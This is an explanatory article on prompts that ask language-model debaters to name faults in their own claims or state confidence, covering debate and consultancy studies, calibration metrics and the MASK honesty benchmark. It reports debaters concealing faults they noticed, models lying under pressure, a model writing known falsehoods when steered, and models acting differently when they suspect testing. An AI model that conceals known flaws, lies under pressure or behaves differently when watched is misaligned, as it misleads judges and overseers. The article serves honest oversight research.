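# Self-audit and confidence prompts for language-model debaters

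## Debate between language models and the failures debaters do not report

Debate between language models is a method for checking answers that the checker could not easily verify alone. Two models, the debaters, argue over a question. A judge, who may be a person or a (usually weaker) model, reads the arguments and decides which side is right. AI safety researchers study debate as a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors do. A judge in that position depends heavily on what the debaters bring up, and debaters often leave out problems with their own claims and sound surer than they should. Two simple prompts may reveal some of these problems and doubts. One asks the debater to name a way its claim could fail, and the other asks for the probability that the claim is right. How well either prompt works depends on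 the format of the debate and on why the debater left the problem out.

### The debate game

The idea of debate between models comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two models receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge picks the winner. This form of debate is competitive, since the game is zero-sum and each model tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

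The running example is a debate about where to go on vacation. The first debater answers Alaska, and the second answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply left that could change the judge's mind. The judge sees a single line of argument rather than every consideration that bears on the choice, but each debater had reason to pick the most damaging reply it could find.

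The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater that lies will tend to lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, and training models to win will push them towards honesty. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that could be false in some settings.

They also gave an analogy from complexity theory for which questions a limited judge might be able to settle. Let H be a quick yes-or-no check that the judge can carry out. Alone, the judge can settle only questions q that H(q) answers directly. If one model may supply a supporting argument x, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning whether some argument x passes the check. With an opponent, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning whether some argument x passes the check whatever reply y the opponent gives. Each further turn adds another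 quantifier. If the number of turns grows polynomially with the size of the question and both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial-time checks can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

In the formula, the opponent's job is to find the y that breaks x. Once the first debater has committed to x, it has no reason to look for that y and would gain nothing by mentioning it.

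### Consultancy, and who picks the side

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a comparison for debate, to test whether having an opponent helps. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may ask questions. The expert must defend the wrong answer half the time. The researchers meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's outputs. A model trained this way learns to sound right if the raters cannot tell true from false.

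Their main experiment used human experts, mostly student debaters, who argued about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, the advantage disappeared (78% in debates and 80% in consultancies), partly because GPT-4 was poor at defending wrong answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did find an advantage for debate with model debaters on the same kind of task. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, and model judges 76% and 54%.

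In both studies the judge could not read the story, which makes the debaters unusually useful. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, several with no hidden text. Debate still beat consultancy, but on the tasks without hidden text it did little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. Work with more recent models has not settled whether debate helps. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, and consultancy gave them no such gain. With weaker models as judges, debate raised or lowered accuracy depending on the judge and the set-up.

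Consultancy is a laboratory baseline, but it also describes ordinary chatbot use, where the user has no second debater to call on. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already the judge in a consultancy.

In ordinary use, the model picks its own answer instead of being assigned one. Kenton and colleagues approximated this with "open" versions of both formats, in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, argues for the answer it would have given if asked directly. They reused their existing transcripts, keeping only those where the assigned side matched the model's own answer. That answer was right on 88% of the questions with a source text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images. In open consultancy, the judges were about equally convinced whether the model was right or wrong. In open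 debate, they rejected far more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones.

A training experiment at Google DeepMind dropped assigned sides. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model on mathematics problems as both a generator, which writes a solution, and a critic, which argues against it. A weaker model judges each exchange eight times. The generator's reward is the fraction of those votes it wins, and the critic's is the remaining fraction. The judge stayed accurate for much longer under this scheme than when the generator trained against it without a critic. The scheme also penalises the generator for any admission that loses it a vote, lowering its reward by an eighth of a point and raising the critic's by the same amount.

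### Cooperative debate

In a second line of research, "debate" means a cooperative procedure, often called multi-agent debate, with no assigned sides and no verdict to win. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of a model answer a question separately, read one another's answers and revise their own. After a few rounds they usually agree. With three copies and two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 67% for a single model to about 82%, while a majority vote reached 69%. A later paper, *Debate or Vote* (2025), attributes most of the gains from multi-agent debate to majority voting rather than to the discussion.

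A model in a cooperative debate loses nothing by admitting a mistake, and its usual weakness is agreeing too readily. Du and colleagues found their models rather "agreeable", and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. A finding about how models report their own doubts in one kind of debate may therefore not hold in the other.

### Two sources of an unreported failure

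An unreported failure is an error or weakness in a debater's claim that the debater does not disclose, either because it has not detected the problem or because it has detected the problem and left it out.

Suppose a debater claims that a short function correctly computes the average of any list of numbers, and the judge does not run the code. The function divides the list's sum by its length, `sum(xs) / len(xs)`. The claim is false because an empty list has length zero, so the division fails and the program crashes.

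In the first situation, the debater has never considered the empty list. It argues, and believes, that an average is defined as the sum divided by the count and that the list 2, 4, 6 correctly gives 4. It does not report the failure because it does not know that its claim is wrong.

In the second situation, the debater identifies the failure but leaves it out of its public argument. Most debate experiments give the model a private space for reasoning that the judge never sees. Here the debater writes in that space that an empty list would cause a division by zero. It then presents the judge with the definition of an average and the example list 2, 4, 6, with its correct result, 4.

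The judge sees the same empty list whether a debater overlooked a fault or concealed it. An opponent may help by challenging the list, but is a better safeguard against concealment than against oversight. In many experiments both debaters are copies of one model, so the opponent probably knows about a fault the debater conceals and has every reason to reveal it, but may miss a fault the debater overlooked, even when instructed to look for faults. Skilled human opponents miss things too. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates their judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had failed to present important evidence when it was needed.

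Without an opponent, concealment is the larger problem. In 52% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong in the same study, the judge could not get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues, who used language models as consultants, put the figure at 74%. Their consultants who defended a wrong answer quoted passages that seemed to support the answer and avoided those that would have disproved it. The judges often suspected this and asked, but a consultant hiding contrary evidence gives much the same reply as one who has none.

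Which of the two sources causes more failures depends on how a debater gets its side. An experimenter who assigns a capable model the wrong answer often creates the second source deliberately, because the model can frequently tell that the answer is wrong. When a model argues for its own answer, its failures come mostly from the first source. In the open formats, the model chose the wrong answer on 12%, 16% and 29% of questions, and it would have given those answers anyway.

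### Why debaters leave things out

The simplest reason debaters don't report their own failures is that they have been asked to win. Even in the original proposal, a debater that changes its mind should lose. In the vacation example, the first debater recommends Alaska, then switches to Hawaii after its opponent argues for Bali. It should lose because it has conceded that Alaska was not the best choice. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that this rule is unnatural in a human discussion, where both sides learn as they go, but justified it on the grounds that fully trained debaters would open with their best argument.

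Models with only ordinary training do not always defend the answer they are assigned. Khan and colleagues found that a debater with the wrong answer would sometimes concede or point out the errors in its own case, which they called self-defeating behaviour. They treated it as a defect because if the debater on the wrong side gave up every time, the judge would score 100% and the experiment would not show whether judges can see through a determined liar. To remove it, they reminded the model of its assigned answer, told it not to concede, and had consultants begin their private reasoning by restating their position and why conceding would be a mistake. One small rewording of the consultant prompt added concessions on a further 3% of the questions. Prompting did not fix the problem on datasets of mathematics and general knowledge, where it is hard to make a wrong answer plausible.

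A small course project in 2024 claimed more success on this kind of material. It assigned GPT-4 wrong answers to abstract algebra questions and found that the model undercut its own case by default, even when told to stick to the assigned answer. A chain of four prompts almost eliminated these concessions. The model first answered the question itself, then listed mistakes that could have led to the wrong answer, then chose one and described it in detail, and finally wrote a complete solution containing that mistake, in the manner of a confident student. This method produces the second source of unreported failure, because the model describes the error and then writes an argument that does not mention it.

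Another small study, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro debated 50 questions, shows how a debater's instructions can conflict. For the mathematics and physics questions, the prompts cast the debaters as experts. Several abandoned their assigned answers midway, and some proposed working out the right answer with their opponent. In one debate, Claude told the human evaluator that it had been instructed to hold its position but that, as a mathematician, it had to admit the argument was wrong. The expert role may have caused this, or the subject may have, since false mathematics is hard to defend in any role. The study gives examples but no comparison that would separate the two explanations.

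Debate prompts still suppress concessions. Carro and colleagues told their debaters, "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement", and instructed them to keep to their perspective even where it conflicted with what they knew. This is reasonable for a test of judges, but it means that the absence of admissions in a transcript is little evidence that the debater had none to make.

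### Two prompts

A self-audit is a prompt that asks a model to name a way its own claim could be wrong, such as "Name one specific case in which your claim would turn out to be false." It works better than a confidence prompt for flaws the debater has not noticed, because it makes the debater look for them. For example, a model that says a function is correct without having considered empty lists may well think of them when asked for an input that breaks the function.

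The other prompt asks for a stated confidence, the probability that a model gives in words or numbers: "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that your claim is correct?" It can only bring out doubt that the model already has, because it doesn't start a search for a particular fault. This makes it more useful for the second source and for the vague unease between the two. A debater that has overlooked the empty list may sincerely answer 97%, while one that noticed the crash and kept quiet might answer 30% if it has no stake in a high number.

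That condition applies to both prompts. A debater trying to win can answer the self-audit with a harmless weakness, such as slowness on very long lists, and report 95% confidence. Whether an honest answer hurts its chances of winning depends on who sees the answer and how the judge reacts to admissions.

Even sincere answers may be of little use. Calibration is how closely a debater's stated confidence matches how often its claims are right. If a debater is well calibrated, about eight in ten of the claims it puts at 80% are true. Discrimination is how well its reports separate right claims from wrong ones, regardless of how confident the debater is on average. A debater that is right 60% of the time and answers "60%" to every question is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help the judge tell its good claims from its bad ones. A self-audit can fail in the same way if the model finds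 an equally plausible fault in everything it says.

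## Testing whether a self-report carries information

A judge can't tell from a single debate whether the debater would have named the same fault, or reported the same 60% confidence, for any claim. A tester can check this beforehand by asking the debater about claims already known to be true or false and seeing whether its answers differ between the two groups. The result holds only for the model and prompt wording tested, so changing either requires a new test.

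### Five prompts on the same claims

The tester compares five conditions.

| Prompt | What the debater does after stating its claim |
|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing more |
| Confidence | Gives the probability that the claim is true |
| Self-audit | Names a specific way the claim could be false, or answers that it found none |
| Both | Does the self-audit, then gives the probability |
| Control | Restates the claim at about the length of a self-audit |

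Suitable claims include solutions to mathematics problems with an answer key and code with hidden tests. The debater must not see the key or the tests. It should also commit to its claim before seeing any questions, since a debater that expects questions may choose a safer claim. If the debater will know about the questions in real use, comparison with the plain condition shows whether expecting them changes how many of its claims are true.

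The restatement control is needed because a self-audit makes the debater write more, and extra writing can change an answer by itself. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, a study of coding agents, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate whether a finished code change was correct. Models told to look for bugs took 23.4 steps on average, while ordinary reviewing models took 12.7. Without a control, we can't tell how much of the difference in their estimates came from looking for bugs and how much from taking nearly twice as many steps. In the debate test, the tester can also ask for a probability after the restatement. If restating a claim lowers confidence in false claims as much as auditing it does, the audit adds nothing.

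The tester should also report results for assigned claims separately from results for claims the debater chose itself. When the debater is assigned a wrong claim, the test mostly measures whether it will admit that it knows the claim is wrong. When it chose the claim, the test mostly measures whether it can find its own mistakes. A debater might do well at one and badly at the other.

### Calibration and discrimination in numbers

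A few defects are detectable without an answer key, such as two opponents' stated chances of winning not adding up to 1, but the standard measures require a key. For N claims, let pᵢ be the stated confidence in claim i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

For the expected calibration error (ECE), the tester sorts the claims into groups by stated confidence. Group k has nₖ claims, of which a share aₖ are true, and their average confidence is cₖ. Then

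ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and truth:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination. Draw one true claim and one false claim at random:

AUROC = P(the true claim has the higher confidence) + ½ × P(the two are equal)

Lower ECE and Brier scores are better. An AUROC of 0.5 means the numbers carry no information about which claims are true, and 1 means every true claim ranks above every false one.

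Suppose a debater makes 100 claims, of which 70 are true, and reports 90% confidence in each. Prompt A changes every report to 70%. Prompt B changes the reports to 85% for the true claims and 60% for the false ones.

| | True claims | False claims | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 90% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Prompt A | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Prompt B | 85% | 60% | 0.285 | 0.124 | 1 |

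With the original prompt, all claims fall in one group, and the gap between 90% confidence and 70% accuracy gives an ECE of 0.20. Each true claim adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each false claim adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25. Prompt B creates two groups. The claims at 85% confidence are all true, so their gap is 0.15, and the claims at 60% are all false, so their gap is 0.60. Weighting these gaps by group size gives an ECE of 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.285.

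Confidence reports under Prompt A are perfectly calibrated but don't help a judge find the 30 false claims. Reports under Prompt B have the worst ECE in the table, but a judge who knew how the debater behaved under that prompt could separate true claims from false ones without error by rejecting every claim rated 60%.

ECE also depends on how the tester chooses the groups. If a single group covered everything from 50% to 100%, prompt B would have an average confidence of 77.5% and an accuracy of 70%, and its ECE would fall from 0.285 to 0.075 without any change in its answers. The tester should therefore choose the groups before looking at the results.

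The Brier score ranks prompt B first because it reflects both properties. When every claim in a group has the same confidence, and a is the overall share of true claims, the score splits into three parts:

Brier = a(1 − a) + Σₖ (nₖ / N)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ / N)(aₖ − a)²

The first part depends only on the mix of claims and is 0.21 here. The second is a penalty added for poor calibration, and the third is a credit subtracted for separating true claims from false ones. Prompt A lowers the score from 0.25 to 0.21 by removing the penalty, but it gets no credit. Prompt B has a penalty of 0.124 and the full credit of 0.21. A better Brier score alone therefore does not prove that a prompt has added information.

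### Uniform and differential shift

To measure how a prompt changes confidence, the tester subtracts the confidence after the prompt from the confidence before it for each claim, then averages the drops separately for true and false claims. Suppose Prompt A lowers confidence by an average of 20 points on both. This uniform shift can improve calibration but can't help anyone pick out the false claims. If Prompt B lowers confidence by an average of 5 points on true claims and 30 on false ones, the shift is differential.

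A differential shift normally adds information, but it can also just widen an existing gap between reports on true and false claims. Suppose a debater reports 90% on every true claim and 80% on every false one, and a new prompt changes these to 85% and 60%. The reports drop 5 points on true claims and 20 on false ones, but the AUROC is 1 both before and after. The tester should therefore check the AUROC along with the two averages.

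Anyone with a set of checked claims can shift or stretch confidence without a new prompt. The usual method is Platt scaling, which passes each stated confidence s through an S-shaped curve:

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(αs + β))

The tester picks the α and β that best fit claims with known answers, then applies the curve to new claims. As long as α is positive, the claims stay in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. In the example, Platt scaling turns the original 90% into 70%, which is all that prompt A achieved. For prompt B, it moves 85% close to 100% and 60% close to zero, which corrects the poor calibration.

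A new prompt therefore has to outperform recalibration of the old one. A fair test is to recalibrate the confidence estimates from both prompts on one set of claims and score them on another. The new prompt is worth using only if it then has a higher AUROC or a lower Brier score. A low ECE is not enough, because recalibration alone can lower ECE. For one of their coding models, Kaddour and colleagues found that the bug-hunting prompt shifted confidence almost uniformly and left the ECE at 0.30, while Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates brought it to 0.01.

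Recalibration needs checked claims. Someone without any might welcome a prompt that makes an overconfident debater more modest, but couldn't tell whether it had made the debater too modest. Both methods also fail when the share of true claims changes. If only 40% of the next batch is true, a flat 70% confidence is 30 points too high, whether it came from prompt A or from a fitted curve. A debater with prompt B's pattern would still give the false claims its lowest confidence.

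### What a named fault is worth

A self-audit produces a sentence instead of a number, so the tester counts how often the debater names a fault when its claim is false and how often it does so when its claim is true. The first rate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, it is the factor by which a named fault should change the judge's odds that the claim is false:

odds after the report = odds before × P(fault named | claim false) / P(fault named | claim true)

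Suppose that, of the same 100 claims, the debater names a fault in 24 of the 30 false ones and 28 of the 70 true ones. The rates are 80% and 40%, a ratio of 2, so a named fault doubles the odds that a claim is false from 30:70 to 60:70. This raises the probability from 30% to 46%. The debater finds no fault in 6 false claims and 42 true ones, so the probability that a claim is false falls to 12.5% when no fault is named.

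A report with a ratio of 2 supports different conclusions in different debate formats. If an experimenter assigns the debater the wrong side half the time, an admitted fault raises the chance that the claim is false from 50% to 67%. A debater that picks its own answer may be wrong only 12% of the time, as on the questions with a source text in Kenton and colleagues' open debates. In that case, the same ratio would raise the chance only from 12% to 21%, and a judge who rejected every claim with an admitted fault would mostly be rejecting true ones.

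If the debater names a fault every time, both rates are 100%, the ratio is 1, and the judge should stay at 30%. This is likely because the prompt "Name one specific case in which your claim would turn out to be false" does not mention that the debater can answer that there is none. Offering that answer explicitly, as in the table of prompts, helps only if the debater uses it more often for true claims than for false ones.

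The other remedy is to check the fault. If a debater warns that its averaging function crashes on an empty list, anyone who can run the code can find out in seconds. Suppose the debater names a fault in all 100 claims, and checking confirms a fault that makes the claim false in 18 of the 30 false claims. The checker also wrongly confirms a fault in 7 of the 70 true claims, perhaps by treating slowness on long lists as an error. The rates are now 60% and 10%, and the ratio is 6. A confirmed fault raises the chance that the claim is false from 30% to 72%, and a fault that fails the check lowers it to 16%. All of this information comes from the content of the fault, so the method works only where the judge can check a specific fault more easily than the whole claim.

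A judge with both a named fault and a confidence figure should not multiply their ratios. A debater that has just found a serious fault will probably also lower its confidence, so multiplying would count some of the same evidence twice. The condition with both prompts lets the tester measure combinations directly, such as how often a claim is false when the debater names a fault and reports confidence below 70%.

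### Telling a lie from a mistake

A debater that reports 95% confidence in a false claim may sincerely believe it. One way to find out is to ask the model what it believes when it has nothing to gain from a false answer. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is a large honesty test based on this idea. In it, a single model answers questions, sometimes under pressure to give a false answer, and there are no debates.

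Each of the 1,500 examples centres on a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. In one conversation, a pressure prompt gives the model a reason to assert something false. It might ask the model to continue a draft that contains a falsehood, or give it facts in private and encourage it to tell the user something different. In a separate conversation, the model answers a neutral question about the same proposition. According to the benchmark's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *MASK*, the tester asks the neutral question three times, then asks two related questions whose answers should agree with the first. If the answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief. Where the pressure prompt supplies the facts, the tester skips this step and assumes that the model knows them.

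Another language model then identifies which value of the proposition each response supports, and a program compares them. The model being tested has lied if its statement under pressure differs from its belief, and it is mistaken if its belief differs from the truth. A model that believes something false and repeats it under pressure is therefore honest but inaccurate. On 150 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, their final verdicts agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

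Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, and all of them gave plainly honest answers less than half the time. Among the best-known models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often (26.6%) and Grok 2 most often (63.0%). Models trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). In a forum post also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers said they were confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

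One reason for that caution is that the honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so evasive answers and missing beliefs both raise it. A Llama model with one billion parameters lied in only 13.1% of cases, half the rate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it gave a plainly honest answer in only 13.9%. In most cases it evaded or had no stable belief to contradict. A debater's self-reports need the same care, because a debater that answers every confidence question with "it depends" would never be counted as lying.

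Scores have risen a lot since then, though not evenly. The top score on Scale Labs' leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, is 96.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking had already scored 95.3% by September 2025 on an earlier version, Scale AI's *MASK*. Between 25% and 35% of responses on the leaderboard are evasive or lack a belief, so a model that scores 95% may be plainly honest only 60 to 70% of the time. *Smarter Models Lie Less* argues from such scores that more capable models lie less, but also warns that models are reaching the top of the scale. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports that most of the seven newer models in that project still followed the old trend towards less honesty with more compute, while two were far more honest than the trend predicts. That difference fits the original researchers' view that a high score probably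 comes from how a developer designs and fine-tunes a model, and it means a tester can't infer one model's honesty from another's.

A developer's newer models can be less honest than its earlier ones. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of charts from Anthropic's system card of April 2026, gives scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported a lower honesty rate than for the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 would write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when a system prompt steered it towards such claims. Its private reasoning identified the claim as false, but it complied, partly because it judged the request "low-harm".

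Whether that is lying is open to dispute. xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 uses a regraded version of MASK in which obvious role-play does not count as a lie. It reports dishonesty rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical forum post, reports that the earlier Grok Code Fast 1 had a rate of 71.9% under ordinary MASK grading, above xAI's own limit of 50%. The models and the grading both changed, so the figures don't show how much more honest Grok became.

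A debater with an assigned side is playing a role, and a judge who knows this is not deceived when the debater argues for something it does not believe. But an insincere confidence estimate can mislead the judge if the judge is supposed to take it as sincere. The tester should therefore compare the debater's self-report, not its arguments, with what it believes when it isn't under pressure.

To tell whether a debater is concealing doubt or is mistaken, the tester opens a fresh conversation, where it has no side to defend and no judge to persuade, and asks how likely the claim is to be true. If the debater gives 30% there and 95% in the debate, it is concealing doubt. If it gives 95% in both and the claim is false, it is mistaken. The fresh conversation should include any arguments the debater had already read, because it can honestly change its mind after reading an opponent's evidence. Ren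 and colleagues left out pressure prompts that offered new evidence for the same reason.

Self-audits also need to test for omissions, because MASK counts only false statements and a debater can hide a fault by leaving it out. An open question, such as "Which inputs would break this function?", gives better evidence of what the model could have reported than "Does this function crash on an empty list?", which reveals the fault to a model that may not have noticed it. If the model regularly mentions the empty list in neutral conversations but never in debates, the debate is suppressing the report.

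These tests don't work if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic considers their behaviour in real use harder to predict as a result. Neutral questions about well-known facts and requests for confidence in answers to textbook problems both look a lot like tests.

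### How many claims a test needs

When a test uses few claims, an uninformative self-report can score well by chance. If a report carries no information and ties are rare, the standard error of its AUROC is about √((m + n + 1) / (12mn)), where m is the number of true claims and n the number of false ones. For 70 true and 30 false claims, this is 0.063. An uninformative report would then score between 0.38 and 0.62 about 95% of the time, so an AUROC of 0.60 from 100 claims is weak evidence that the report works. Narrowing the range to 0.45–0.55 takes about 600 claims in the same proportions.

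The number of claims of the rarer kind, true or false, limits how precisely AUROC can be estimated. If a debater makes 100 claims and 12 are false, a self-report that carries no information can score anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.67 by chance. For one of the coding models Kaddour and colleagues tested, successes were the rarer outcome, at 22 of 100 tasks. For another model, estimates made after seeing the finished code had an AUROC of 0.58, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.70, calculated by repeatedly resampling the tasks (bootstrapping). Those estimates may therefore carry a modest amount of information or none.

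Likelihood ratios are just as uncertain. In the example where the debater named a fault in 24 of 30 false claims and 28 of 70 true ones, the ratio of 2 has a 95% interval from about 1.4 to 2.8. A judge who starts with a 30% probability that a claim is false should therefore end up between 38% and 55% when the debater names a fault. Chance also inflates ECE, which counts gaps between confidence and accuracy in either direction as error. A perfectly calibrated debater whose 100 claims fall evenly into ten confidence groups will typically have an ECE of about 0.1.

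Asking about the same claim several times shows how stable a debater's answers are. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times, GPT-4o lied at least once in 63.0% of the examples, compared with 44.5% on a single run. A debater that conceals a fault in one debate out of five could easily pass a test that asks only once. Repeated questions do not replace new claims, though, and a tester who counts ten answers about one false claim as ten independent pieces of evidence will get confidence intervals that are far too narrow.

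Comparing two prompts is somewhat easier than measuring either one, provided both are tested on the same claims. The tester can resample the claims and calculate the difference between the prompts each time. Claims that are hard to judge under one prompt tend to be hard under the other, so much of the noise cancels out. A real difference can therefore show up even when the two prompts' separate confidence intervals overlap.

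## Asking for confidence in a claim

The confidence a model reports depends heavily on how the question is worded. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence on the same questions in three ways. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five verbal categories, or decided whether to answer or pass when a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The three kinds of report hardly agreed. Their correlations, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, were 0.13 between numbers and categories, 0.25 between categories and decisions, and −0.07 between numbers and decisions. Comparing a self-audit with a badly worded confidence question will therefore mostly measure the effect of the wording.

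Nearly all the evidence on wording comes from question answering, where the model has no opponent or judge. It concerns confidence that a claim is true, which in a competitive debate differs from confidence in winning.

### Early methods

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues proposed a measure called P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The tester asks the model whether its answer is correct and, instead of reading the reply, looks up the probabilities the model gives to the words "yes" and "no":

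P(True) = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

A tester can measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities instead of asking the model to state it, but some commercial models don't offer access to them. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues found that chat models' written probabilities were better calibrated than the token probabilities of their answers. They also tried asking for several guesses with a probability for each. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), Xiong and colleagues showed that the written probabilities were still too high. One of their alternatives was to ask the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree as the measure of confidence.

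As a measure of confidence, agreement between repeated answers remains hard to beat. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues found that it had a worse expected calibration error than verbal categories (0.070 against 0.037) but scored twice as high on the part of the Brier score that rewards separating right answers from wrong ones. It takes more compute because the model has to answer perhaps ten times, and it works poorly for long arguments that come out differently each time.

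Newer models still overstate their confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on exam questions, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Both developers now have newer models. GPT-5.2 did well, with an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.88. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse, with an ECE of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.79. It reported a confidence of exactly 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those were right.

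### A number or a word

Asking for a number is more convenient because the tester can put it directly into the formulas for calibration and discrimination. A typical question is "How confident are you that the claim is correct? Give a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty)."

Models leave most of the 0 to 100 scale unused. The six main models in Dai and Wang's study used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. A scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better for every model. The researchers measured how much of the available information about correctness the reports kept, with 1 meaning all of it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.95 on the 0 to 20 scale and 0.92 on the 0 to 100 scale, and LLaMA-4-Maverick scored 0.89 and 0.82. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse. A scale starting at 60 did much worse, because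 the models kept choosing numbers near the top.

The verbal version offers a fixed list: "How likely is the claim to be correct? Choose one: almost no chance, unlikely, about even, likely, almost certain." Its main advantage is that models seem less likely to express certainty in words than in numbers. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model given scenarios that called for uncertainty expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it used a numerical scale. The drawback is that someone has to assign each category a number before calculating an ECE or a Brier score, though AUROC needs only the order of the categories.

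### Before or after the answer

A tester can ask for confidence before the model answers: "Read the question but do not answer it yet. How likely are you to get it right?" A model may judge its chances more realistically before it has produced a fluent answer. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, showed three models ten questions at a time and asked how many they could answer correctly, then collected the answers separately. On expert-level chemistry, where GPT-4o was right about a third of the time, its ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.16. On easy questions, the method could worsen calibration by making models underconfident. Llama 3 70B's ECE on college biology rose from 0.01 to 0.17.

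That pattern looks partly like a uniform shift, and an estimate for ten questions together can't show which of the ten answers is wrong. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models for their confidence on each question separately, before and after answering. Asking afterwards improved calibration and discrimination in nearly every setting. The gains were mostly modest and largest in mathematics, where working through a problem can reveal how hard it is.

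It is more natural to ask a debater for its confidence after it has made a claim, with a question such as "How likely is it that the claim you have just made is correct?" A question asked beforehand is about the debater's ability to answer, not the particular claim the judge must assess. Asking beforehand also makes little sense when an experimenter has assigned the claim.

### The model's own answer or someone else's

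The tester must also decide whether to ask in the conversation where the model gave its answer or in a fresh one. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested one part of this choice, whether the answer appears in the model's message or the user's. In one version, the answer appeared as the model's earlier reply, followed by a question about "your answer". In the other, the user presented the original question and the same answer together and asked about "the answer".

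The researchers tested six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The main test used MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and covered all four options for each question, right or wrong. They measured confidence through P(True), a stated percentage, and seven categories from "very low" to "very high".

| Measure | Extra confidence in "own" answer | ECE, "own" answer | ECE, user's answer |
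|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Verbal categories | 26.8 points | 0.50 | 0.24 |

These are averages over the six models, and the paper's headline figure of up to 26% comes from the last row. The models varied widely. With verbal categories, Qwen3 30B was 46 points more confident in an answer when it was presented as its own, while Llama 3.1 70B was only 2.5 points more confident. The bias also appeared on the other two benchmarks, school mathematics (GSM8K) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), where the average gap ranged from 8 to 20 points depending on the measure. GPT-5.2, tested only on MMLU, showed gaps of 8 to 22 points.

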